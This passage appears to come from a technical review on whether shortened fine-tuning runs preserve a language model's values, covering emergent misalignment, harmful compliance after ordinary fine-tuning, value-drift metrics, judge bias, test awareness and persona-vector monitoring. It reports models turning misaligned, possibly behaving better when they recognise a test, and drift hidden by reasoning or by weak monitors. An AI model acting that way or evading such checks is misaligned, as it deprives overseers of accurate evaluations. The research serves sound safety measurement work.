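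Ordinary data can have the same effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on five subsets of Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, ranked by how much each was expected to weaken safety. Smaller learning rates did less damage. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the model trained on the riskiest subset gave harmful answers to 13.9% of harmful requests, far fewer than at higher rates. But the five subsets ranked in the same order at every rate. A compressed run with the wrong learning rate might therefore show correctly which data are worst for a model's values but give a badly wrong estimate of how far those values move.

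In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and tended to peak at batch sizes of 10 to 20. *DataRx* (2026) compares safety loss and task accuracy at several learning rates. It disputes the earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

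Extra passes through the data do not necessarily make up for a low learning rate, even for learning a skill. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), three passes at a low rate gave slightly better results on the new task than two, but worse results than two passes at a higher rate. The experiments measured forgetting but did not measure values.

The most useful numbers for compression are older. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports a grid of runs in which Llama-2-7b-Chat made one pass over Alpaca, another set of everyday instructions. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to harmful requests. The original model gave highly harmful answers 0.3% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so at these rates:

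| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Because every run made one pass, a batch of 128 meant an eighth as many updates as a batch of 16. The run with batches of 16 and the lower learning rate can serve as the full-length run, and its drift was 23.6%. Increasing the batch to 128 at the same learning rate gives 16.1%, and raising the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ as well gives 34.2%. By interpolation, a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ would reproduce the 23.6%. The square-root scaling rule would set the rate at 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the linear rule at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Both exceed the higher rate in the grid, so either would probably overshoot by ten points or more.

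The grid was not designed for this comparison. The figures don't show variation across seeds, and adjusting Adam's other settings might have narrowed the difference. Alpaca is also a single dataset with no chronological order, unlike a company's weekly conversations. Still, training on the same data in fewer, larger steps clearly changed the amount of harmful compliance, and whether it rose or fell depended on the learning rate.

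More training on ordinary data does not always produce more drift, either. In the same work, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers 31.8% of the time after one pass over Alpaca, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, usually grew as training on insecure code went on. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that its compressed run will drift less than the full-length run just because it has fewer steps.

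A smaller change to the schedule produced a smaller shift. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two versions of their plain fine-tuning procedure. One grouped examples of similar length and took 936 updates per task, while the other mixed lengths and took 1,032. Across three task orders, harmful compliance averaged 38.3% and 41.7% for Llama-3-8B, and 69.6% and 71.2% for Mistral-7B. The researchers say that such small shifts do not establish equivalence.

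A rough calculation supports their caution. Llama's compliance had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three seeds of one order. If the other orders vary as much across seeds, the 90% interval for the difference of 3.3 points runs from about zero to nearly 7, so the two procedures would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. At least one order must also have moved by about 6 points, more than the average did, because the standard deviation across the three orders fell from 16.8 to 10.8 points.

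### Runs matched on training loss

If matching the task score is not enough, a laboratory might match the training loss, since the loss can keep falling after the model has mastered the task. In a relevant experiment on learning schedules, Zhang and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice using cosine schedules (the learning rate falls smoothly), cosine schedules with restarts (it jumps back up and falls again) and three kinds of cyclic schedule (it rises and falls repeatedly). The cosine runs lasted about 300 steps, with the learning rate rising from its starting value over the first 5, 30 or 80 steps.

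To search for a schedule that did less damage to alignment, the team computed a Max Score Difference. With L for a run's loss and S for its alignment score out of 100, it is

the largest value of S_A − S_B over all pairs of runs with L_A < L_B and S_A > S_B.

Suppose run A ends with a loss of 1.20 and a score of 45, and run B with a loss of 1.25 and a score of 40. Run A has learned the data better and is also better aligned, so the pair contributes a difference of 5. A large value would suggest that some schedule found a different and safer solution.

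The largest difference in harmlessness fell from 15.7 points with 24 questions about harmful behaviour to 2.1 with 320. On general user questions, it fell from 18.8 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200. The 24-question figures were large because taking the maximum over many pairs favours those whose difference is inflated by chance. Pure sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 to 320 should divide the 15.7 points by 3.7, leaving 4.3. The observed 2.1 was lower, probably because runs with lower loss tended to be worse aligned, and noise had to exceed this real difference before a pair could count.

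When used to judge equivalence, the Max Score Difference can miss differences in alignment between runs that have learned the data almost equally well. Suppose run A has a loss of 1.20 and an alignment score of 40, and run B has a loss of 1.21 and a score of 60. The measure ignores this 20-point difference because the better-aligned run has the higher loss. A test of compression should take the absolute difference in score over all pairs of runs whose losses agree to within a set tolerance.

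Loss also predicted alignment much better on harmfulness questions than on general ones. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 harmfulness questions, so loss accounted for about 71% of the variation between runs. On the 200 general questions, the correlation was 0.51, and loss accounted for about 26% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but the schedules may also have affected answers to the general questions in ways that loss does not capture.

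There are two further reasons to be cautious about the result. First, the runs were all badly misaligned, with an average alignment score of 18 out of 100 on the harmfulness questions, which leaves little room for one schedule to score much worse than another. Second, the loss curves converged despite their different beginnings, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may not have reached meaningfully different solutions.

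### Do the two results conflict?

Schreiber and Goldstein's results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, although the first seem to show that training choices matter greatly for alignment and the second that they hardly matter. Schreiber and Goldstein compared early checkpoints with late ones, and a low learning rate with a normal one, so their models had undergone different amounts of effective training. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one run could be better aligned than another without having a higher loss. Both results would hold if alignment depended almost entirely on the loss.

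Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most of their runs, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss. A fall in loss from 0.10 to 0.09 would then go with as much extra misalignment as a fall from 1.0 to 0.9. A model that already writes insecure code every time can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of each word, and by then small reductions in loss may go with large changes in alignment. This would explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 changed so much after its coding score had levelled off. Testing this explanation would require plotting the alignment gap against the loss at each checkpoint of the insecure-code runs.

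A laboratory should therefore match its runs on held-out loss rather than task score, and should match the logarithm of the loss closely when the loss is small. A test of LoRA ranks suggests that matching on loss is a necessary check but not a sufficient one.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. The hypothesis was that a tightly constrained model cannot learn a new skill, so it amplifies an existing persona that would write bad code. A very low rank would leave too little room to learn anything, and a high rank would leave enough to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank.

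Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, while the loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Beyond the peak, models with lower loss were less misaligned, the reverse of the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' runs. So the relation between loss and alignment seems to hold only while the form of the trainable weights stays the same. A laboratory that lowers the rank of its compressed run to save computing time changes that form as well as the schedule.

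The evidence is weak, though. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions ("what is your wish" and one about making a quick buck) produced most of the effect. For ranks above 192, Cundy had to quantize the model to 4 bits to fit it in memory, so the decline at high ranks may partly reflect quantization. Models with lower loss also answered in code more often, which the judge tended to rate as incoherent, and incoherent answers did not count as misaligned.

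### The order of the tasks

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two task orders in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a study of how to choose safer training examples. Their baseline trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on randomly chosen examples from four datasets in turn, starting with Dolly in both orders. The model gave harmful answers to 7.8% of 520 harmful requests when the remaining order was medical questions, school mathematics and reading comprehension, and to 15.5% when it was reading comprehension, medical questions and mathematics.

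It is hard to say how much of the doubling is chance. The study's main experiments use three seeds, but it reports neither a seed count nor a spread for these two orders. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, the same baseline scored 17.2% (5.6), where the bracketed figure is presumably a standard deviation. If seeds varied that much here and each order had one run, two runs of the same order would typically differ by about 8 points. With three seeds per order, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points, and a 7.7-point gap would still be inconclusive.

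The second order also raised the average task score from 45.9 to 51.6, so the two orders led to different performance as well as different values. The second order was not worse for every method. With elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, the harmful-response rate fell from 15.5% to 12.8%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide stronger evidence by testing all six orders of three tasks. Besides the large spread on Llama, they found that Mistral-7B's harmful compliance ended between 57.9% and 76.2% depending on the order, while the standard deviation across three seeds of one order was only 1.3 points. Much of the difference depended on which task came last. Llama's compliance was 10.4% after training on science questions as the first task, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the orders that put science questions last.

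If real conversations behave the same way, the last few weeks of a company's six months influence the endpoint more than the first few. A compressed run that shuffles all the weeks spreads that influence evenly, so it would be most misleading when the final weeks were unusual. This is another reason to enlarge batches only within each week.

Training order does not always matter so much. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a method that trains a model for harmlessness first and helpfulness second, and reversing the two lowered the average score only from 86.25% to 82.09%. But that score averages a harmlessness rate and a helpfulness win rate, so it can stay steady when one rises and the other falls.

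*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares small models that learned an artificial language under two different curricula and then went through the same kind of fine-tuning. Models from one curriculum kept to a rule of the language more reliably after fine-tuning than models from the other. The difference persisted when the experimenters varied the learning rate tenfold and the batch size from 10 to 200, with ten seeds for each setting. At least in this experiment, changing the size of the updates did not cancel the effect of the earlier curriculum.

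## Behavioural tests of values and persona

Most experiments on training schedules scored a single disposition, such as compliance with harmful requests. Comparing values requires a whole value profile, and the most direct way to get one is to give both endpoints the same questions and score their answers. The smallest difference this can detect depends on the questions, the number of answers and the model that scores them.

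### Measuring a stance

The stance profiles in *Value Drifts* began with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues turned the prompts into questions, sorted them by topic, discarded the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of eleven topics. A question about the current immigration rate would be excluded as purely factual, but "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" qualifies.

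The model under test answers each question five times, and a judge model, GPT-4o, gives the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose for each answer. An ambiguous answer can therefore count as 60% support and 40% neutral. The model's score for stance s on topic T is the average over all questions x and answers y:

v_θ(T)_s = E[p(s | x, y, T)]

Drift magnitude is the score at a later checkpoint minus the score at an earlier one. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the score comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in the run. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a dataset of real chat logs, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When it was trained on Alpaca, its neutral score rose by only 0.01 and its support score by 0.15. The stances in the data explain the difference, since 72% of the relevant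 WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Drift time is a fraction, so it can be compared between a run of 6,500 steps and one of 813. But it also depends on measurement precision, because a score reaches a wide confidence interval sooner than a narrow one. If a topic's score barely changes, the interval may include the starting value, which makes the drift time meaningless.

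The judge seems reliable enough for this task. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers. The neutral category is a bigger problem because it combines refusals (62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples) with balanced discussions (38%). Two endpoints could therefore have the same neutral score even if one refuses to discuss immigration and the other presents both sides.

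### Comparing two endpoints on one topic

Suppose a laboratory measures these stances on immigration:

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Full-length endpoint | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Compressed endpoint | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The full-length run lowered support by 0.08, raised neutrality by 0.20 and lowered opposition by 0.12. The compressed run lowered opposition by the same amount, raised neutrality by 0.12 (60% as much) and left support unchanged.

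The laboratory subtracts one endpoint's score from the other's on each question to check whether the 0.08 gap in neutrality could be due to the choice of questions. If these 50 differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their average is 0.25/√50, or 0.035, and the 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14. The endpoints fail the equivalence test because the interval extends past the margin of 0.05, which is a quarter of the full-length drift.

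They would have failed whatever the average difference, because the interval extends 0.059 to each side and the margin is only 0.05. If the true difference were zero, they would need about 214 questions on this topic alone to have an 80% chance of passing. More questions would not make up for testing only one seed of each schedule. Equal averages could also hide opposite shifts, if one endpoint had become more supportive on border controls and less so on work visas.

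### One dataset, three algorithms

Bhatia and colleagues also tested whether the training algorithm affects a model's values when the data stay the same. They wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked one side as preferred. They then trained the same starting model separately with DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO rewards answers that a separate model rates highly and penalises straying from the starting model. SimPO has no such penalty, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

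When the preferred answers supported immigration, Llama-3-3B's support score rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. When they opposed it, the opposition score rose by 0.46 with DPO, 0.02 with SimPO and 0.08 with PPO.

The researchers attribute the differences to the algorithms' objectives. But they ran DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate they used for the other two algorithms, and larger updates may explain part of its effect. They varied the penalty strengths and SimPO's margin, but that does not rule out this explanation. Compressed runs often raise the learning rate too, so it matters here how much of the effect came from the rate rather than the objective.

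But update size cannot be the whole explanation. On UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, SimPO raised the support score for climate action by 0.27 and DPO raised it by only 0.01, even though DPO used a higher learning rate. The researchers describe drift on such data as minimal, but a shift of 0.27 would be far outside most equivalence margins.

PPO did not always preserve stances either. In a Llama model first fine-tuned on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. Those figures are doubtful because the appendix gives the same 198 drift magnitudes for a Qwen model, presumably through a copying error.

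### One misalignment rate or eight behaviours

Studies of emergent misalignment usually report a single number, the share of misaligned answers to a short list of questions. The best-known list is the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers much less often on 48 questions fixed in advance, so the result depends heavily on which questions are selected.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader benchmark called EMERGE. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each behaviour has its own scoring instructions, and two judge models from different families score every answer. The benchmark leaves out items on the same subject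 as the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code does not count as broadly misaligned merely for writing malware.

If r_b is the rate of behaviour b, M the original model and M′ the fine-tuned one, the shift is

Δ_b = [r_b(M′) − r_b(M)] / [1 − r_b(M)].

The shift is the increase in a behaviour's rate divided by the largest increase possible from its starting rate. A rise in deceptive answers from 60% to 77% gives a shift of 0.425, while a rise from zero to 17% gives 0.17. This scaling helps in comparing behaviours with different starting rates, but it would complicate an equivalence test, because the same margin would allow a different number of percentage points for each behaviour.

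Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and compared the 104 fine-tuned models in pairs. The rate on the eight well-known questions predicted the average size of the shift well (rank correlation 0.84) but predicted poorly which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates, the largest gap on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the team resampled the test items for a single model. The largest gap was most often in deception.

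Most of these pairs probably tied at zero, since exact ties at other rates are rare and 51 models with a rate of zero would alone produce 1,275 pairs. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on the short list but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The short list is therefore least informative when misalignment is low, and drift from ordinary conversations would probably fall in that range.

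The comparison overstates the likely gap between the endpoints of compressed and full-length runs because it includes pairs with different starting models and different data. Each of the 104 models also came from a single seed, so the experiment does not measure how much the profile varies between two runs of the same schedule.

### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can damage a model so that it rambles or misunderstands questions, and a judge may mistake this for bad values. Like many such tests, EMERGE scores each answer for coherence out of 100 and excludes those that score 50 or below. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points across the thirteen datasets.

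Excluding incoherent answers can create a difference in misalignment rate between two endpoints that give the same number of misaligned answers. Suppose each endpoint gives 100 answers, 10 of which are misaligned but coherent. If the first gives no incoherent answers and the second gives 25, their misalignment rates are 10/100 (10%) and 10/75 (13.3%).

Loss of ability is hard to separate from a change in values. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift of the eight models, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Some of its extra hallucinations may therefore reflect ignorance rather than changed values. A compressed run with too high a learning rate could do similar damage. A laboratory should therefore report coherence and ability as separate scores, and check whether its conclusion still holds when it counts incoherent answers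 as misaligned.

### The smallest drift a test can detect

A test of values should give the same result when the model hasn't changed, which is easy to check by running the test twice. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran every model twice on the same questions. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, measured self-interest by whether a model declines money, access or influence that its task does not require. Another thirty measured whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests measured refusal.

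Across 40 set-ups, the two self-interest scores for the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two set-ups, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, it was about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

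Adding questions would help more than improving the judge, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. New questions add more information than rewordings of a question, since answers to rewordings tend to be similar.

An equivalence test needs slightly more data than this. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors. Kaplan's most precise null comparison for self-interest used 30 questions and had a detectable drift of 2.5 points. With the 1.5-point margin from the sycophancy example, it would need about 90 questions. A comparison with a detectable drift of 8 points would need about 930. These figures account for variation from the choice of questions for one pair of models, but not for variation between seeds.

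Measuring rare behaviours requires especially large samples. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Asking the same eight questions hundreds of times does not provide that many independent answers, because the answers to one question are not independent evidence about other questions.

### Judge errors that do not cancel

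Kaplan argues that a judge can be imperfect, and even less capable than the models it scores, because the same errors affect both models and cancel in the comparison. Errors that add the same amount to both scores do cancel, but a judge that misses a fixed share of bad answers makes the difference between the models look smaller than it is.

Kaplan's judge for medical advice understates differences between endpoints. It labelled all the correct answers safe but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones. If two endpoints differed by 6 points in their true rate of harmful advice, the measured difference would be about 4.6 points, and with enough data the endpoints could pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. A laboratory can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates.

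Judge errors that depend on an answer's style are worse, because they can create a difference between the endpoints or hide one. If the compressed endpoint writes longer or more formal answers and the judge scores formal answers as more cautious, the bias affects that endpoint more. Running the same model twice won't reveal this bias, because the style is the same both times. To detect it, people would have to check a sample of answers from each endpoint without knowing which model wrote them.

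The server that runs the model can also affect the score. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between server instances running the same unmodified model, so the two models being compared should run on the same server.

### Reasoning can hide a difference

Kaplan's most important result for compression came from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers. With 75% harmful answers and reasoning switched on, the model's self-interest score was 1.2 points worse than a control trained on correct advice. The 90% interval for this difference lay within 3 points of zero, so the two models would have passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30.4 points worse than the control.

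A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, letting the model write 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before answering cut the gap from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was rarely misaligned, so the model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and mainly changed how the model answers directly.

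The models produced by full-length and compressed runs could match when they reason before answering but differ when they don't, or the reverse. A laboratory should test both modes, particularly if it sometimes shortens or disables reasoning to save money.

An average over many dispositions can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions, Kaplan found no clear change in the overall score after harmful fine-tuning (−2.6 points, interval −8.2 to +2.4), although the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points.

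### Questions that look like tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. This did not seem to affect the results, because answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted about as much as answers to the others. But the evidence is limited, since Kaplan wrote all the questions for the experiment and did not compare them with real user questions.

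Models also sometimes recognised a test without changing their behaviour. When 100 examples of harmful medical advice preceded each question, Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning for 75% of the questions, but its self-interest score stayed within one point of its score after correct examples.

A laboratory replaying a company's recorded conversations can keep some out of training and use them as a source of natural test questions. It can give the users' messages to both endpoints and score the replies for flattery or deception. This removes the easiest clues that the model is being tested, though a model that still suspects a test can behave well on purpose.

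### Scores that depend on other models

A laboratory can also have models judge one another. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2026), a group of models answers a set of scenarios and then compares the answers against a constitution, a written description of a value system. The method combines the judgments into one score per model, giving more weight to judgments from models that score well.

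*Side Effects of Character Training* applies this method to eleven versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different constitution, such as lovingness, sarcasm or sycophancy. The judges scored every version on all eleven constitutions. Training raised a version's score on its own constitution by an average of 156 points. An increase of 140 points corresponds to 2.2 times as much trust from the judges.

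The side effects were sometimes as large as the intended effects. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original on misalignment, while the model trained on the misalignment constitution gained only 115. Training for lovingness lowered the score for goodness. Comparing only the traits a company meant to train would miss such changes.

Using the endpoints as judges is risky in an equivalence test. If compression changes an endpoint's values, it may also change that endpoint's judgments and so alter the scale for every model in the group. A fixed panel of outside judges would avoid this. The weighting also makes little sense for a constitution that describes misalignment, because a badly behaved model is not necessarily a good judge of bad behaviour.

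The same experiments combined three character-trained models with three system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The prompt explained 57% of the variation in misalignment scores but only 5% of the variation in lovingness. Two endpoints that match under one system prompt could therefore differ under another.

Value rankings are also relative scores. Researchers ranked 265 values in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage. They used 43,960 questions that each force an implicit choice between two values. The ranking changed most during supervised instruction tuning and DPO, and least during the final round of reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down.

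A ranking of 265 values may contain much less information than its length suggests. In many leading models, a value's rank depended strongly on how often acting on that value meant refusing a request, so a change in a model's overall tendency to refuse could move dozens of values together. Two runs can also produce models with the same ranking even if one model's preferences are much stronger.

### Personality questionnaires

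Personality questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but models' descriptions of themselves often predict their behaviour poorly. A standard questionnaire also uses one wording for each item, so a reaction to a particular phrase can look like a change in personality. Answer format can affect results even in behavioural tests. Kaplan describes an experiment by Dickson in which the misalignment rate doubled when the models had to answer in a structured data format.

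Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found a closer link between questionnaires and behaviour when they used questionnaires as training data. They fine-tuned leading models on answers to questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and as few as 36 items produced significant shifts in other behavioural tests. Training on questionnaire answers can therefore change behaviour, but the study does not show that a questionnaire would detect a change caused by ordinary conversations.

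Questionnaires work best as a supplement in a compression study, with each item worded several ways and asked under more than one system prompt. A difference between the two final models' answers would be a reason to investigate, but matching answers would be weak evidence that the models have the same values.

### Scoring fixed answers

Sampling is an inefficient way to measure rare behaviour because most answers do not show it. A more sensitive method is to write a good and a bad answer to each prompt in advance and compute the probability the model assigns to each. This reveals a small rise in the probability of the bad answer even if the model would almost never write it.

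Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use a measure of this kind. For an answer y of |y| tokens, they average the log-probability of each token, given the prompt x and the preceding tokens:

q_M(y | x) = (1/|y|) Σ log P_M(y_t | x, y_<t)

Model M's preference for the misaligned answer is S_M = q_M(misaligned) − q_M(aligned). Subtracting the original model's preference gives the shift, ΔS_M = S_M − S_B. Averaging q_M over tokens prevents an answer from scoring lower just because it is longer.

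They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They measured the shift on ten pairs of answers and, separately, sampled 1,344 answers from each model:

| Training data | Average shift, ten fixed pairs | Misaligned share of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.290 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 0.296 | 34.5% |
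| Sports | 0.290 | 27.3% |

Each model had a positive shift on nine of the ten pairs. On 50 other pairs, which the researchers had also used to select parts of the network for study, the average shifts were larger, at 0.448, 0.470 and 0.412.

A shift of 0.29 per token is large. If both answers are 50 tokens long, it multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by e^(50 × 0.29), or about two million. The measure has no sampling noise, so a shift a hundred times smaller could still be detected on the same answers, though it might be no larger than the difference between two runs with different seeds.

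Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether fixed answers detect small changes better than sampling does, and all three of their models were badly misaligned. The financial model gave misaligned answers 7.7 points more often than the medical one, but the two models' preferences shifted almost equally on the ten pairs. The two measures used different prompts and need not agree, but the result is a reason not to convert a shift in preference into a rate of behaviour. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, which may have favoured its own writing style.

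A laboratory can compare a compressed endpoint with a full-length one by subtracting their preferences, S_C − S_F, because the original model's preference cancels. The answers in each pair should come from neither endpoint. They should also match in length, tone and format, or a change in writing style may look like a change in values. Even well-matched pairs will miss a new kind of bad answer that nobody wrote down, so the laboratory still needs to sample some answers from the endpoints.

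### Divergence between whole outputs

A broader measure compares the probabilities that the two endpoints give to every possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for a prompt x is

D(F‖C) = Σ_y P_F(y | x) log [P_F(y | x) / P_C(y | x)].

To estimate the divergence between the two endpoints, the laboratory samples answers from the full-length endpoint, computes the log-probability of each under both endpoints and averages the difference. This needs no judge or list of traits. The divergence is zero only if the endpoints give every answer the same probability.

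A very small divergence between two runs guarantees similar behaviour. If the divergence over the whole answer is D, then by Pinsker's inequality the rates of any behaviour on a prompt can differ by at most √(D/2). To guarantee a difference of no more than 2 percentage points, D must be at most 0.0008. Two full-length runs with different seeds would probably exceed that, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

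A larger divergence is weak evidence of a difference in values, because style can account for most of it. Suppose the full-length endpoint uses bullet points in 50% of its answers and the compressed endpoint in 80%, while flattery appears in 10% and 13% respectively. If formatting and flattery are independent, their contributions to the divergence add. Formatting contributes 0.223 and flattery 0.004, so flattery accounts for less than 2% of the total.

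Bhatia and colleagues examined two widely used preference datasets and found that most pairs of preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. Training on such pairs could make a model's outputs differ considerably from those of another model with similar values.

A laboratory can remove much of the effect of style by having a judge label each answer, for instance as flattering or not, and then computing the divergence between the two runs' labels. The result again depends on the judge, and it covers only the dispositions that the labels describe.

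## Trait directions read from activations

Unlike behavioural tests, comparing activations along a trait direction doesn't require sampled answers or a judge to score them. On a fixed set of prompts, the comparison has almost no random error, so it detects even tiny differences between two endpoints. It is harder to tell whether those differences have anything to do with the trait.

### Building a direction

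Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They built directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to monitor and predict changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, apply the method like this:

1. They write instructions that bring out the trait and opposite instructions that suppress it.
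2. The model answers 20 questions under five wordings of the instruction.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the team discards answers that fail on either.
4. For each remaining answer, they record the activations at one layer and average them over the answer's tokens.
5. They subtract one group's average from the other's.

A trait direction is v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻, where h̄⁺ is the average activation when the model shows the trait and h̄⁻ is the average when it shows the opposite.

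Subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions, but not other features that tend to accompany the trait. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their misalignment direction may also encode the content or style of the answers, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. A sycophancy score could therefore rise because a model has become chattier or refuses less.

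Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reduces this problem by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations must come from the description of the speaker. The resulting directions still overlapped a little with directions for writing style.

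The method fails altogether for some traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried 53 traits in two models. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples, so there were no activations to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant of the model did work. A value profile built from directions may therefore miss the traits that safety training suppresses most strongly.

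### Projecting two endpoints onto one direction

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, take directions for seven traits from the model before fine-tuning and use them to follow every later checkpoint, as the basis of a misalignment monitor. At each checkpoint they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations at the last token of the prompt, and project the average onto each direction. The same procedure works for two endpoints. Let d be v divided by its length, and let h̄₀, h̄_F and h̄_C be the average activations of the starting model, the full-length endpoint and the compressed endpoint. The shifts along the trait direction are

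Δ_F = (h̄_F − h̄₀) · d and Δ_C = (h̄_C − h̄₀) · d.

The difference between the endpoints is Δ_C − Δ_F = (h̄_C − h̄_F) · d. The starting model's activations cancel, but the direction d still comes from that model. If the laboratory built a separate direction from each endpoint, a difference in scores could come from the directions instead of the models.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model that has only three activations. Under flattering instructions the average is (5, 6, 2), and under blunt ones it is (2, 2, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On neutral prompts, the three models give:

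| Invented example | Average activation | Projection onto d | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (3, 3, 2) | 4.2 | |
| Full-length endpoint | (4, 4, 4) | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Compressed endpoint | (6, 2.5, 1) | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Both runs have moved 1.4 units towards sycophancy, so they match exactly on this trait. But their activations are 3.9 units apart, nearly three times the shift, and all of that difference is at right angles to d. A real model's average activation has thousands of dimensions (5,120 in the one Nadaf studied), so a handful of trait directions covers very little of that space.

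The units of a projection onto a trait direction have no natural meaning, so it is hard to choose an equivalence margin. A margin based on the spread across seeds would not show whether users would notice a difference of that size. To learn that, the laboratory would have to compare projections with behaviour across many fine-tuned models.

### How well projections track behaviour

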